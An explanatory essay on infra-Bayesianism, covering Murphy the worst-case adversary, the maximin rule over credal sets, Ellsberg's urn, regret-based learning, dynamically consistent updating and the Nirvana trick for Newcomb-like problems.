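# Murphy, the worst-case adversary in infra-Bayesianism

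## Who Murphy is and what the maximin rule says

Murphy is the imagined adversary in infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions in a world too complicated for it to model exactly. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, set out the theory in 2020, beginning with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions over what might happen, rather than the single distribution an ordinary Bayesian agent has. It judges each plan as if Murphy picks the distribution in the set under which that plan does worst.

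### How a Bayesian learner becomes certain of a falsehood

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation, given the actions and observations so far. The learner assigns each hypothesis a prior probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in. If the true environment is on the list with a prior probability above zero, the setting is called realizable. Brittany Gelb (2025) explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that the learner's predictions are then guaranteed to eventually match what happens, at least for the course of action it actually follows. If the true environment is not on the list, the setting is called non-realizable, and this guarantee no longer holds.

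A world of two bits is enough to show the damage. Call the four possible worlds A (0,0), B (0,1), C (1,0) and D (1,1). Suppose a learner gives A, B and C a probability of one third each and gives D nothing, and suppose the true world is D. The learner looks at the first bit and sees a 1. That rules out A and B, so Bayes' rule yields

P(C | first bit is 1) = (1/3) / (1/3 + 0) = 1.

The learner is now certain that the second bit is 0 and would bet on it at any odds, but it is wrong. The error came from its list of hypotheses, not from the calculation.

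More data does not always fix this. In one of Gelb's examples, a learner watches coin flips and assumes that they are independent, with a fixed but unknown bias. If the flips in fact alternate between heads and tails, its estimate settles at one half, which is about as good as its hypotheses permit. But if the flips come in runs of doubling length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), the estimate never settles. At the end of each run, the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that has just been coming up, but the next run is twice as long and consists entirely of the other side.

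Kosoy argued in a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk research, that a realistic agent cannot include the truth among its hypotheses. An agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each of them must be computationally simpler than the agent. The real world is not simpler, because it contains the agent and perhaps other agents just as complex. In Kosoy's words, Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

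A commenter on Gelb's essay pointed out that a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis that it could never compute. For example, an unknown function on graphs might return either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to each other, or the size of the largest group in which no two are joined. Both are very hard to calculate in general, but one query, on a graph with every pair of points joined, is enough to distinguish them. Someone replied that such cases are contrived, and that nobody is likely to find a list of hypotheses that people can write down, that an agent can feasibly learn from, and that contains an exact description of the universe. That seems right, and the argument doesn't require a stronger claim.

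### Credal sets

An agent that cannot describe the whole world might still be able to describe part of it. Suppose the world is an endless string of bits, and the agent suspects that every odd-numbered bit is 0 but has no idea about the even-numbered bits. A Bayesian must still assign probabilities to the even-numbered bits, and even fifty-fifty is a definite claim about how often each pattern will turn up. An infra-Bayesian instead admits every distribution under which the odd-numbered bits are certain to be 0, whatever it implies about the others, and doesn't weight any of these distributions against another.

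Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty to which an agent assigns no single probability. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. A credal set expresses this uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) traces the term to the philosopher Isaac Levi. In infra-Bayesianism, a credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so it has a worst member. "Convex" means that if two distributions p and q are in the set, so is every mixture of them.

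Convexity sounds like a substantive assumption, but for an agent that looks only at the worst case it costs nothing. Fix what the agent is going to do. Its expected utility under a mixture is then the same mixture of its expected utilities:

EU(αp + (1 − α)q) = α·EU(p) + (1 − α)·EU(q), for α between 0 and 1.

An average of two numbers is never below the smaller of them, so adding all the mixtures to a set can't lower the minimum. It can't raise the minimum either, because the original distributions are still in the set.

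The odd-bits hypothesis can be true even if no computer could generate the even bits. The theory can handle non-realizable settings because the agent does not need the exact truth among its hypotheses, only a set that contains it. In the two-bit world, the hypothesis "the first bit is 1" corresponds to the set of all distributions over C and D. An agent that holds this set has not ruled out D, so it will not bet heavily on the second bit.

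### The rule, and who moves first

The agent still needs some way to choose. Let a policy be a complete rule saying what the agent does after every possible history of observations, and let S be the set of environments that the agent's hypothesis allows. Each policy, run in each environment, has an expected utility EU(π, e). The maximin rule is

π* = argmax over policies π of [ min over environments e in S of EU(π, e) ].

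Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses the policy whose worst result across the environments in S is best. (Gelb's later series of posts, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, states the rule in terms of losses, where it becomes minimax.) Kosoy and Appel argue in the 2020 introduction that, since the environment could be anything in the set and there are no probabilities to average with, "we might as well go with the maximin policy". They define Murphy as "whatever force is picking the worst-case environment".

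The minimum sits inside the maximum, so Murphy picks an environment after seeing the agent's whole policy. Gelb describes a bet in which this order matters. Omega, a very good predictor, will ask one of two yes-or-no questions. The answer to each is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the other. The agent may bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

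Bob, a Bayesian, has a single distribution over the answers and over which question Omega will ask, and he assumes that his bet doesn't affect either. Whatever that distribution is, once he hears the question, at least one of the two answers has a probability of a half or more. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = 5 cents by betting on that answer, so he bets. But Omega has foreseen how Bob would answer both questions. Bob is right about both only a quarter of the time, and in the other three quarters Omega can ask him one that he gets wrong. His actual expected return is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round.

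Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, allows for every way Omega might select the question. Murphy can look at any plan that involves betting and choose a selection method that makes it lose on average. Declining is worth zero whatever Murphy does, so Ingrid declines. If Murphy had to move first, Ingrid could find a profitable reply to any one method, just as Bob believes he has.

The maximin rule guarantees that if the true environment is in S, the agent's expected utility will be at least the minimum it calculated. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a first proof-of-concept agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, and they also present the maximin value as a guaranteed lower bound, not a prediction of the average case. The calculation does not imply that the worst case is likely. Suppose an agent earns a dollar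 for each bit it predicts correctly and knows only that the odd bits are 0. Its guarantee covers only the odd bits, because Murphy will make every guess at an even bit fail. If nobody is working against the agent, some of those guesses will succeed and it will earn more. A friendly environment doesn't always raise the payoff, though, and Ingrid gets zero however friendly Omega is.

### Ellsberg's urn

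The best-known case for reasoning this way is much older than infra-Bayesianism. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Daniel Ellsberg (1961) described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportion. He asked readers to choose between two bets on a ball drawn at random. Bet I pays $100 if the ball is red, and bet II pays $100 if it is black. He then asked them to choose between bet III, which pays $100 on red or yellow, and bet IV, which pays $100 on black or yellow.

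People very often prefer I to II and IV to III. Someone who maximizes expected utility cannot have both preferences, whatever probabilities they assign to the three colours. If those probabilities are R, B and Y, preferring I to II requires R > B, while preferring IV to III requires B + Y > R + Y, which means B > R. Changing the size of the prize does not remove the contradiction. The pattern also violates the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, by which a choice between two options should not depend on what they pay in cases where both pay the same. Bets III and IV are bets I and II with $100 added to each if the ball is yellow.

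The maximin rule yields the common pattern. The credal set contains every distribution that assigns probability 1/3 to red, λ to black, and 2/3 − λ to yellow, where λ is between 0 and 2/3. Following Ellsberg, $100 is worth 6 units of utility and $0 is worth 0.

| Bet | Pays on | How Murphy colours the 60 balls | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | makes no difference | 1/3 × 6 = 2 |
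| II | black | all yellow | 0 |
| III | red or yellow | all black | 1/3 × 6 = 2 |
| IV | black or yellow | makes no difference | 2/3 × 6 = 4 |

The maximin rule prefers bet I to bet II, because their worst cases are 2 and 0, and bet IV to bet III, because their worst cases are 4 and 2. Murphy chooses the colours of the balls separately for each bet, all yellow for one bet and all black for another, so no single urn or probability distribution explains both choices.

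Murphy can choose the colours of the 60 balls, but he can't change the 30 red ones or decide which ball is drawn. The rule therefore compares the bets by their worst expectation, not their worst payoff. Each of the four bets can pay either nothing or $100, so someone who compared only the possible payoffs would be indifferent among them, as Ellsberg observed.

It is less clear how much the urn example proves. Ellsberg reported that many thoughtful people, apparently including Savage, stood by their choices after seeing that they conflicted with the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some later experiments suggesting that the pattern is rarer than its fame implies. It also reports a rival explanation by Al-Najjar and Weinstein: people offered a bet suspect that it is rigged, and an ordinary probabilistic model that includes this suspicion can reproduce their choices. Ellsberg's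 own proposal was also milder than pure maximin. He divided the weight between the worst case and a best-guess distribution, depending on how much the person trusted the guess. He called this attitude conservatism rather than pessimism, because his subject "does not actually expect the worst" but acts as though it were somewhat more likely than his best estimate implies. An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't actually expect the worst either, but it gives all the weight within a credal set to Murphy's choice.

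### Where the rule comes from

The statistician Abraham Wald had already defended a minimax rule in 1950 as reasonable when the experimenter has no prior distribution or does not know it. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler supplied a short list of axioms in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper that became a journal article in 1989. They proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when the agent acts as if it had a utility function and a closed convex set of distributions, and ranked its options by their minimum expected utility over the set.

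Most of the conditions are standard, but two are distinctive. Certainty-independence means that mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, never reverses a preference between them. Savage-style theories require this for mixing with any third option, sure or not. Uncertainty aversion means that an agent indifferent between two gambles likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. Ellsberg's urn shows why a mixture can be better. A bet on black alone or on yellow alone has a worst-case expected utility of 0. If a fair coin decides between the two bets after Murphy has coloured the balls, the expected utility is 2 however he coloured them, because black and yellow balls together make up two thirds of the urn.

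So neither credal sets nor the maximin rule was new in 2020. Kosoy said on AXRP that she and Appel took imprecise probability, which was already used in mathematical economics, and that their main novelty was to connect it with the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts repeatedly and learns from the results. They also generalized the sets so that an agent's plans stay consistent as it learns, and applied the result to problems like Newcomb's, where something in the environment predicts the agent and acts on the prediction. The most similar approach in machine learning is probably robust reinforcement learning, which also optimizes against the least favourable model in a set. Aryal and colleagues note that it is typically limited to environments that do not respond to the agent's policy.

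### Can the agent hide a coin from Murphy?

Murphy sees the policy before moving, so an agent might try to avoid the worst case by acting at random. Ingrid could toss a fair coin to decide whether to bet on yes or no. If Omega can't predict the toss, she is right half the time whichever question she gets, and the bet is worth 5 cents.

When the agent has random bits that the environment cannot predict, it and Murphy play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Kosoy has remarked that the agent's behaviour is then a Nash equilibrium strategy, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its own strategy alone. In Ingrid's case, the equilibrium pairs her coin toss with an Omega who picks questions without regard to the answers. Her toss is a best reply to that Omega, so a Bayesian who believed in such an Omega could also choose it. Always betting on yes is an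 equally good reply, but it exposes Bob to a loss of 47.5 cents, so the maximin rule excludes it. Infra-Bayesian behaviour in this setting is thus a special case of Bayesian behaviour.

Kosoy and Appel nevertheless build their 2020 theory on deterministic policies, which assign one action to each history. One reason is that the infinite-reward version of the Nirvana trick, their device for handling predictors, fails for randomized policies. The other is that a randomized policy assumes a source of random bits that the rest of the world can neither read nor influence, and an agent that is part of the world may not have one. Their examples are a nanobot too small to carry a good random number generator, and a generator that drifts towards 0 in a strong magnetic field.

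They solve this by making the coin part of the environment. Using a random number generator becomes an action, the bits it returns become an observation, and the agent's hypothesis has to specify how far those bits can be trusted. If the hypothesis guarantees that the coin is fair and that Omega cannot foresee it, Ingrid tosses it and bets. If the hypothesis leaves that open, Murphy controls the coin too, and she declines, as before.

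## Learning what Murphy cannot do

Ingrid's choice depends on her hypothesis, so how she arrived at it is important. An agent with a single credal set would have to get that set right before observing anything. An infra-Bayesian agent instead starts with many hypotheses and learns which ones it can rely on.

### Laws and the prior over them

Each hypothesis is called a law because it limits what Murphy may choose. "Every odd-numbered bit is 0" is a law. A law can also involve chance. For example, it might let Murphy set the probability of a 1 on every seventh bit anywhere between 20% and 40%, with a random draw then determining the bit. Some laws are too loose to be useful. If the agent knows only that the next position in a game will be a legal chess position, Murphy can answer any move with checkmate.

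The agent gives each law Θ a prior probability ζ(Θ). It finds the worst case inside each law separately and then averages these worst cases:

V(π) = Σ over laws Θ of ζ(Θ) · [ min over environments e allowed by Θ of EU(π, e) ].

The agent chooses its policy as if chance picked a law according to the prior and Murphy then picked the worst environment that law allows. If every law allowed exactly one environment, this would be the same as maximizing Bayesian expected utility. With only one law, it is the maximin rule.

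Regret measures how well a policy copes with a law. It is the shortfall between the best guarantee available to someone who knew the law and the guarantee that the policy provides:

Reg(π, Θ) = max over π′ of [ min over e of EU(π′, e) ] − min over e of EU(π, e).

A policy has learned a set of laws if its regret under every one of them shrinks to zero as γ, the factor by which the agent discounts each later step, approaches 1 and the agent has more and more time to experiment. Some sets of laws can't be learned. Suppose that under one law, doing X first brings permanent bliss and doing Y first brings permanent misery, and under another law the reverse is true. Whatever the agent does first, it has high regret under one of them. The theory doesn't solve the problem of such traps. Kosoy proved that an agent can learn laws with finitely many states if the agent can always get from any state to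 any other, whatever Murphy does.

The agent learns what Murphy cannot do from outcomes that are better than an unconstrained Murphy would allow. An unconstrained Murphy would make every guess fail, so if the agent guesses 0 on every fourth bit and keeps being right, something probably constrains him, and the agent can give more weight to laws that fix those bits. It can't rule out that Murphy is letting it guess correctly now to hurt it more later, so its policy must also cover what to do if the guesses start failing.

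Appel compared two laws about a coin that the agent bets on. Under one, Murphy chooses the coin's bias once, at the start, and an agent that estimates the bias from past flips will do well in the long run whichever bias he chose. Under the other, Murphy chooses a new bias before each flip, so no number of past flips helps the agent predict the next one.

### The square-free sequence

David Matolcsi, who studied the theory on a research training programme, devised an example of what low regret guarantees in a non-realizable setting. A whole number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it. For example, 10 is square-free, but 12 is not, because 4 divides it. The example uses the sequence with a 1 at every square-free position and a 0 everywhere else, which begins 1110 1110 0110. A learner predicts each bit, and its score is the share it gets right.

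The learner knows only finite-state patterns, which a machine with a fixed number of internal states could generate, perhaps with some randomness. A machine without randomness eventually repeats itself, which the square-free sequence never does. If the machine uses randomness, the chance that it keeps matching the sequence shrinks towards zero.

Suppose a classical learner has low regret on every finite-state hypothesis. We can change its policy so that, as long as the bits so far match the square-free sequence, it guesses 0 at square-free positions and 1 at the others. The new policy gets every bit of the square-free sequence wrong. It still has low regret on every hypothesis, because under each one the bits soon differ from that sequence and the learner returns to its original policy. Low regret on the hypotheses therefore guarantees nothing about how the learner performs on this sequence,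 not even that it will notice that every fourth bit is 0.

Matolcsi granted that there is no clear reason why a real learner would contain such a clause. Some Bayesian predictors also provably avoid this kind of failure. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that Solomonoff induction learns that every even-numbered bit is 0, even if no computer could generate the odd-numbered ones. Solomonoff induction is an idealized predictor that takes every computable sequence into account, though no computer can run it.

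Suppose an infra-Bayesian learner has the law "every fourth bit is 0, and Murphy chooses the rest" among its hypotheses, and its regret under this law is at most a small number ε.

1. The best possible guarantee under the law is 1/4. Guessing 0 on every fourth bit secures that much. Murphy can make all the other guesses wrong, so no policy secures more.
2. Regret of at most ε means that the learner's own worst case under the law is at least 1/4 − ε. It scores at least that much on every sequence the law allows.
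3. The law allows the square-free sequence, because 4 is a square and divides every fourth position.
4. The learner therefore gets at least 1/4 − ε of the square-free sequence right.

If the policy had fallen well below a quarter on the square-free sequence, Murphy would have produced that sequence, because he was bound only by the law about fourth bits. The policy's regret under the law would then have been high.

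The learner can have other true laws, and the strictest of them sets the guarantee. A law that fixes every fourth and every ninth bit at 0 covers 1/4 + 1/9 − 1/36 = 1/3 of the bits. Adding every twenty-fifth bit raises the share to 36%, and adding more squares brings it towards 39%, the share of zeros in the whole sequence. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) states more generally that an algorithm with low regret on all its laws earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true law guarantees.

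The guarantee covers how many bits the learner gets right, but not which ones. Suppose the extra clause were instead "as long as the bits match the square-free sequence, guess 1". The share of square-free numbers among the first N tends to 6/π², so this learner scores about 61%. It also gets every fourth bit wrong forever, despite the simple pattern. Its regret stays low because Murphy could hold it to 25%, so he gains nothing by triggering a clause that lets it score 61%.

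Matolcsi was only moderately satisfied with this and would have found it more natural to prove that the learner gets the fourth bits right. Kosoy replied that the agent's overall performance is what matters, and that particular correct guesses are only a means to it. She added that a wrong guess on a fourth bit might, in some environments, make other bits easier to guess. Her reply is a good answer if only the score matters, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to be sure that the agent has learned a particular fact.

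### Strokes and meteors

One reader of the 2020 introduction objected that in the worst case he would die of a stroke in the next few seconds, and that he doesn't choose his plans by how well they do in that case. Kosoy answered that the agent doesn't either, because it has a prior over many laws. Some of these laws cap the probability of a stroke at a low figure. The agent can learn such a law and plan accordingly, so it assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn.

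Another reader imagined a gambler at a row of slot machines while a meteor might be about to come through the ceiling. Say the gambler gives 95% to a law N, under which the machines behave normally, and 5% to a law M, under which anything can happen. Then

V(π) = 0.95 · V_N(π) + 0.05 · V_M(π),

where V_N and V_M are the worst cases under each law. If Murphy can kill the gambler under M whatever the gambler does, V_M(π) is the same number c for every policy. The second term is then the constant 0.05c, which can't change the order of the policies, and the gambler plays as if N were certain. This is true however terrible c is. It would also be true of a meteor that made everyone happy forever.

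Under a real meteor law, payoffs would vary somewhat with the gambler's actions, since some actions, such as phoning one's parents, are worth more if the end is near. Suppose the call gains g under M and loses k under N. The gambler makes it if 0.05g > 0.95k, so the gain has to be more than 19 times the loss. A call with a small k may pass this test, but giving up the evening's play for a series of farewells probably won't.

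Appel distinguished this from full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor, where the meteor and the normal evening are two possibilities inside one law and the gambler maximizes the smaller of V_N(π) and V_M(π). The meteor is always the worse of the two, so only V_M matters. Any gain from the farewells therefore outweighs any loss at the machines, and the factor of 19 no longer applies.

The same arithmetic applies to the worry that the agent would burn energy to leave Murphy less to do harm with. There could be a law under which the possible harm grows with the energy available. The agent would burn energy for this reason only if the gain under that law, weighted by the law's probability, exceeded the weighted loss from wasting energy in a normal world. Appel thought the agent would more likely behave normally and start burning energy only if things began to go badly.

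The reply to the stroke objection works if the prior gives reasonable weight to a law that limits the danger. If every law allowed the stroke, no amount of experience would stop the agent from planning for it.

### Updating on what the agent sees

A prior over laws isn't enough, because the agent also has to update each credal set as observations come in. Applying Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in the set fails, and Appel and Kosoy use two imaginary environments to show why. In both, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails".

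- In COPY, it earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which of the two it is in. Before the coin lands, its four possible policies have these expected rewards:

| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
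|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best policy is to always say "tails". If the coin lands heads, updating the environments separately leaves both in the set, because heads had probability one half in both. Saying "heads" now earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer "tails".

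The problem gets worse if REVERSE HEADS pays 0.1 instead of 0 for saying "heads" when the coin lands heads. Matching the coin is then worth 0.3 in the worst case, still below 0.5. But once the agent has seen heads, the worst case is 0.1 for saying "heads" and 0 for saying "tails", so it says "heads" and abandons the plan it correctly judged best before seeing the coin.

What it has lost is the value of the branch in which the coin landed tails. An agent that would have said "tails" there had 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 coming from that branch in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. In the original version of the game, carrying these amounts forward gives:

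- "heads": 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so the worst case is 0.25;
- "tails": 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so the worst case is 0.5.

The agent again prefers "tails", with the same numbers as before the coin landed. This is an example of dynamic consistency, which means that if two policies differ only in what they do after some observation, the agent ranks them the same way before and after that observation.

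For this, each member of the agent's set has to be a pair (m, b). Here m is a probability distribution restricted to the observations that are still possible. It is not rescaled to total 1, so its total is the probability that the original distribution gave to what the agent saw. The number b is the expected value contributed by the branches that did not happen. After heads, m has a total of 0.5 for both COPY and REVERSE HEADS, while b is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. An infradistribution is a closed convex set of such pairs that meets some further technical conditions. To value a plan, the agent adds b to the plan's expected utility under m for each pair, then takes the minimum. A credal set is the special case in which every total is 1 and every b is 0.

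The agent needs both the scaled-down distributions and the value from the other branches. Suppose distribution P gave the observation a probability of 0.5, Q gave it 0.01, and the agent would earn about 0.8 on every branch under either. With the scaled-down distributions alone, P would be worth 0.4 and Q 0.008, so Murphy would choose Q just because it gave the observation such a low probability. With the other branches included, Q is worth 0.008 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.8, the same as P, so Murphy no longer has that reason to choose Q. Q also affects the decision less than P does, because what the agent does now can change Q's total by at most 0.01, compared with 0.5 for P.

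The drawback is that b depends on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done had it observed something else, so its updated beliefs can't be separated from its goals and plans as a Bayesian's can. One reader asked why the agent should care what its earlier self wanted once it knows that the coin landed heads. Kosoy answered that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, and that regret is defined from the standpoint of the prior, so an algorithm built to keep regret low should stay consistent with that standpoint. She accepted that an earlier self sometimes has reason to trust a later one's judgement over its own, for example when the later self has done more computation.

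### How fast an agent can learn

Low regret in the limit says nothing about how long learning takes. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 answer this for simple settings.

The simplest setting is prediction. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a learner that may name several labels at once. Its answer counts as right if at least one of those labels is correct and the true hypothesis, which may itself allow several labels, rules out none of the labels named. Depending on the class of hypotheses, the best achievable number of mistakes over N rounds is, up to logarithmic factors, constant, proportional to √N, or proportional to N, in which case the learner never really improves.

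The other results concern bandits, named after slot machines. In each round the learner picks an arm and sees an outcome that determines its reward. Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gave each arm a credal set in place of a single distribution. In every round an adversary, in effect Murphy, picks any distribution from the chosen arm's set. He needn't pick the same one twice, and he may react to everything that has happened. Later papers call these robust bandits. Regret over T rounds is

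R_T = T · V* − (expected total reward),

where V* is the best worst-case reward per round that any arm has under the true law. The learner is compared with someone who knows the law but not what Murphy will do next. Work on adversarial learning more often compares it with the best single action in hindsight, but Appel and Kosoy point out that in reinforcement learning this can force regret that grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

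| Result | Setting | Regret | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | bandits whose laws are linear constraints on the outcome probabilities | about √T | no guarantee |
| Appel and Kosoy | the same bandits | about √T, with a smaller factor for the number of dimensions | not addressed |
| Appel and Kosoy | repeated episodes of H steps with S states and A actions | about H√(S³AT) over T episodes | not efficient |
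| Kosoy and Pathak | linear bandits with ball-shaped sets of arms and outcomes | about √T | polynomial time |

Regret of order √T means that the average loss per round falls like 1/√T. Ignoring constants, it is about 1% after 10,000 rounds. The result for episodes improves on an earlier bound that grew like T^(2/3), but it depends more heavily on the number of states. With rewards scaled the same way in both results, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A. With ten states and two actions, that threshold is 20 million episodes.

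*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) presents the polynomial-time learner. The simpler version keeps a region of combinations of arms and average outcomes that it treats as possible. This region starts very small, as if Murphy could do almost nothing. The learner picks the arm whose worst outcome within the region is best and plays it many times. If the average outcome falls inside the region, the reward is roughly what the learner expected or higher. If it falls outside, Murphy has done something the learner had not allowed for, and the learner enlarges the region. Each enlargement multiplies the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so there are only about log T of them. The learner may never discover everything Murphy could have done, but it loses nothing from options he never uses.

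This version has regret of about T^(2/3). The faster version checks the running average after every outcome and stops playing an arm once the evidence against it is strong enough. Kosoy and Pathak credit the improvement to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, which worked from their notes. No learner can improve on √T regret by more than logarithmic factors, because these bandits include ordinary linear bandits, for which that limit was already known.

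Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the shape made by all probability distributions over a finite list) or if the arms form a general polytope (a solid with flat faces). In these cases, even an agent that knows the true law can't find the arm with the best worst case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which this planning problem is easy but learning is still hard.

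## How Murphy handles Newcomb's problem

In the bandit problems, what Murphy can do in a round depends on the arm the learner plays. In other problems, a predictor responds to what the agent would do. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which Omega, the predictor from Ingrid's bet, puts two boxes in front of the agent. Box A is transparent and holds $1, and box B is opaque. The agent may take box B alone or both boxes. Omega has already put $100 in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

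Whatever box B contains, taking both boxes yields $1 more than taking B alone. Causal decision theory, which judges an action by its effects, therefore recommends taking both. But if Omega always predicts correctly, agents who take only box B leave with $100 and agents who take both leave with $1.

Kosoy described Newcomb's problem on the AXRP podcast as a special case of non-realizability. If Omega can predict the agent, the agent can't also predict Omega, since each would need a complete model of the other. So the agent has Knightian uncertainty about what Omega predicted, and Murphy chooses the prediction.

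### The Nirvana trick

The maximin rule alone gives the wrong answer. Suppose the agent's hypothesis allows two environments, one with box B full and one with it empty. Taking only B earns 100 if it is full and 0 if it is empty, while taking both boxes earns 101 or 1. Murphy leaves B empty in either case, so the worst cases are 0 and 1, and the agent takes both boxes. The hypothesis doesn't require Murphy to fill B for an agent that would take only B, even though he sees the agent's policy before he moves.

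An environment responds only to the history so far, not to the agent's policy, so the agent can't simply add "Omega predicts my policy correctly" to an environment. Kosoy and Appel get around this with the Nirvana trick. Each environment contains a fixed prediction of what the agent will do, and if the agent ever acts against that prediction, it enters Nirvana, a state of infinite reward.

| | Omega predicted "only B" | Omega predicted "both" | Worst case |
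|---|---|---|---|
| Take only B | 100 | ∞ | 100 |
| Take both | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

Murphy wants the agent's reward to be low, so he always picks the true prediction. Taking only box B now beats taking both boxes by 100 to 1. The agent also can't observe evidence against the assumption about Nirvana, because a predictor that is always right never makes a false prediction.

One of the two versions of the trick gives the agent infinite reward for exposing a false prediction. Even a tiny chance of exposure then deters Murphy, so this version covers more problems than the other. But it makes the mathematics awkward, and it fails if the agent randomizes. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between one box and two has some chance of contradicting either prediction. Its expected reward would therefore be infinite whatever Murphy did, and tossing the coin would look like the best possible policy.

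The other version gives the agent the maximum reward of 1 at every later step. It fits more neatly with the theory of learning but covers fewer problems. Murphy will accept a false prediction if the agent loses more reward from it than it gains from the chance of Nirvana. This version therefore works only if the situation that would expose the false prediction isn't too unlikely or too far in the future.

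The 2020 theory also excludes some predictors even with infinite reward. In a repeated game, it allows an Omega that fills the box only if it predicts that the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds, but not an Omega that requires this in every future round. With that requirement, a change of plan in the extremely distant future would have a large effect now. Kosoy and Appel exclude such predictors to prove that a best policy exists.

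### When box B is transparent too

In the transparent version, the agent sees whether box B is full before choosing, so a policy specifies a choice for each case. For example, "both/one" means that the agent takes both boxes if B is empty and only B if it is full. Omega predicts one of the four possible policies and fills box B if and only if the predicted policy takes only B when B is full. The agent reaches Nirvana only if its action differs from the one Omega predicted for the situation the agent actually sees.

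| Agent's policy | Predicted one/one (B full) | Predicted one/both (B empty) | Predicted both/one (B full) | Predicted both/both (B empty) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one/one | 100 | 0 | 100 | ∞ | 0 |
| one/both | ∞ | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | 0 |
| both/one | 100 | ∞ | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| both/both | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

The two policies that take both boxes when B is empty, both/one and both/both, have the same worst case of $1. If Omega predicts correctly, both/one earns $100 and both/both earns $1, but the maximin rule gives the agent no reason to prefer both/one, so the agent may choose both/both. The rule even ranks one/one, which would also earn $100, below both/both.

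The trick fails here because Murphy can make a false prediction that the agent never disproves. If the agent's policy is both/one, Murphy predicts both/both and leaves the box empty. The agent sees the empty box and takes both, as predicted. The prediction is wrong only about what the agent would do if it saw a full box, which never happens.

Pseudocausality rules out such problems by requiring that the environment not depend on what the agent would do in situations of probability zero. More exactly, suppose a hypothesis allows some distribution over histories when the agent follows one policy. If a second policy acts the same way in every history to which that distribution gives positive probability, the hypothesis must allow the distribution for the second policy too. Transparent Newcomb violates this condition. An agent with the policy both/both finds the box empty and takes both boxes.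 The policy both/one would act the same way in that history, but under the rules of the game an agent with that policy always finds the box full.

A perfect predictor isn't always a problem. Suppose Omega instead fills box B if it predicts that the agent would take only B on seeing it *empty*. If that is the agent's policy, Murphy can't show it an empty box, because the agent's choice would then prove the prediction false. He has to fill the box, and the agent can then take both boxes and earn 101. Appel drew the general distinction that this approach works when the agent accepts a loss in a bad situation to keep it from arising, but fails when the agent has to give something up in a good situation, such as the extra $1 beside a full box, to let it arise.

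### A predictor that sometimes errs

Now let Omega make a mistake 1% of the time in the original transparent game, leaving the box empty when it meant to fill it or the reverse. The agent then has some chance of seeing a full box and some chance of seeing an empty one, whatever Omega predicted. If the prediction is wrong about either situation, the agent has at least a 1% chance of reaching Nirvana, and 1% of infinity is still infinity. Every mismatched pair in the table becomes infinite, so Murphy has to predict each policy correctly:

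| Policy | Expected reward under the true prediction |
|---|---|
| one/one | 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99 |
| one/both | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 101 = 1.01 |
| both/one | 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1 = 99.01 |
| both/both | 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 101 = 2 |

The agent chooses both/one, which is the right policy, and expects about $99.

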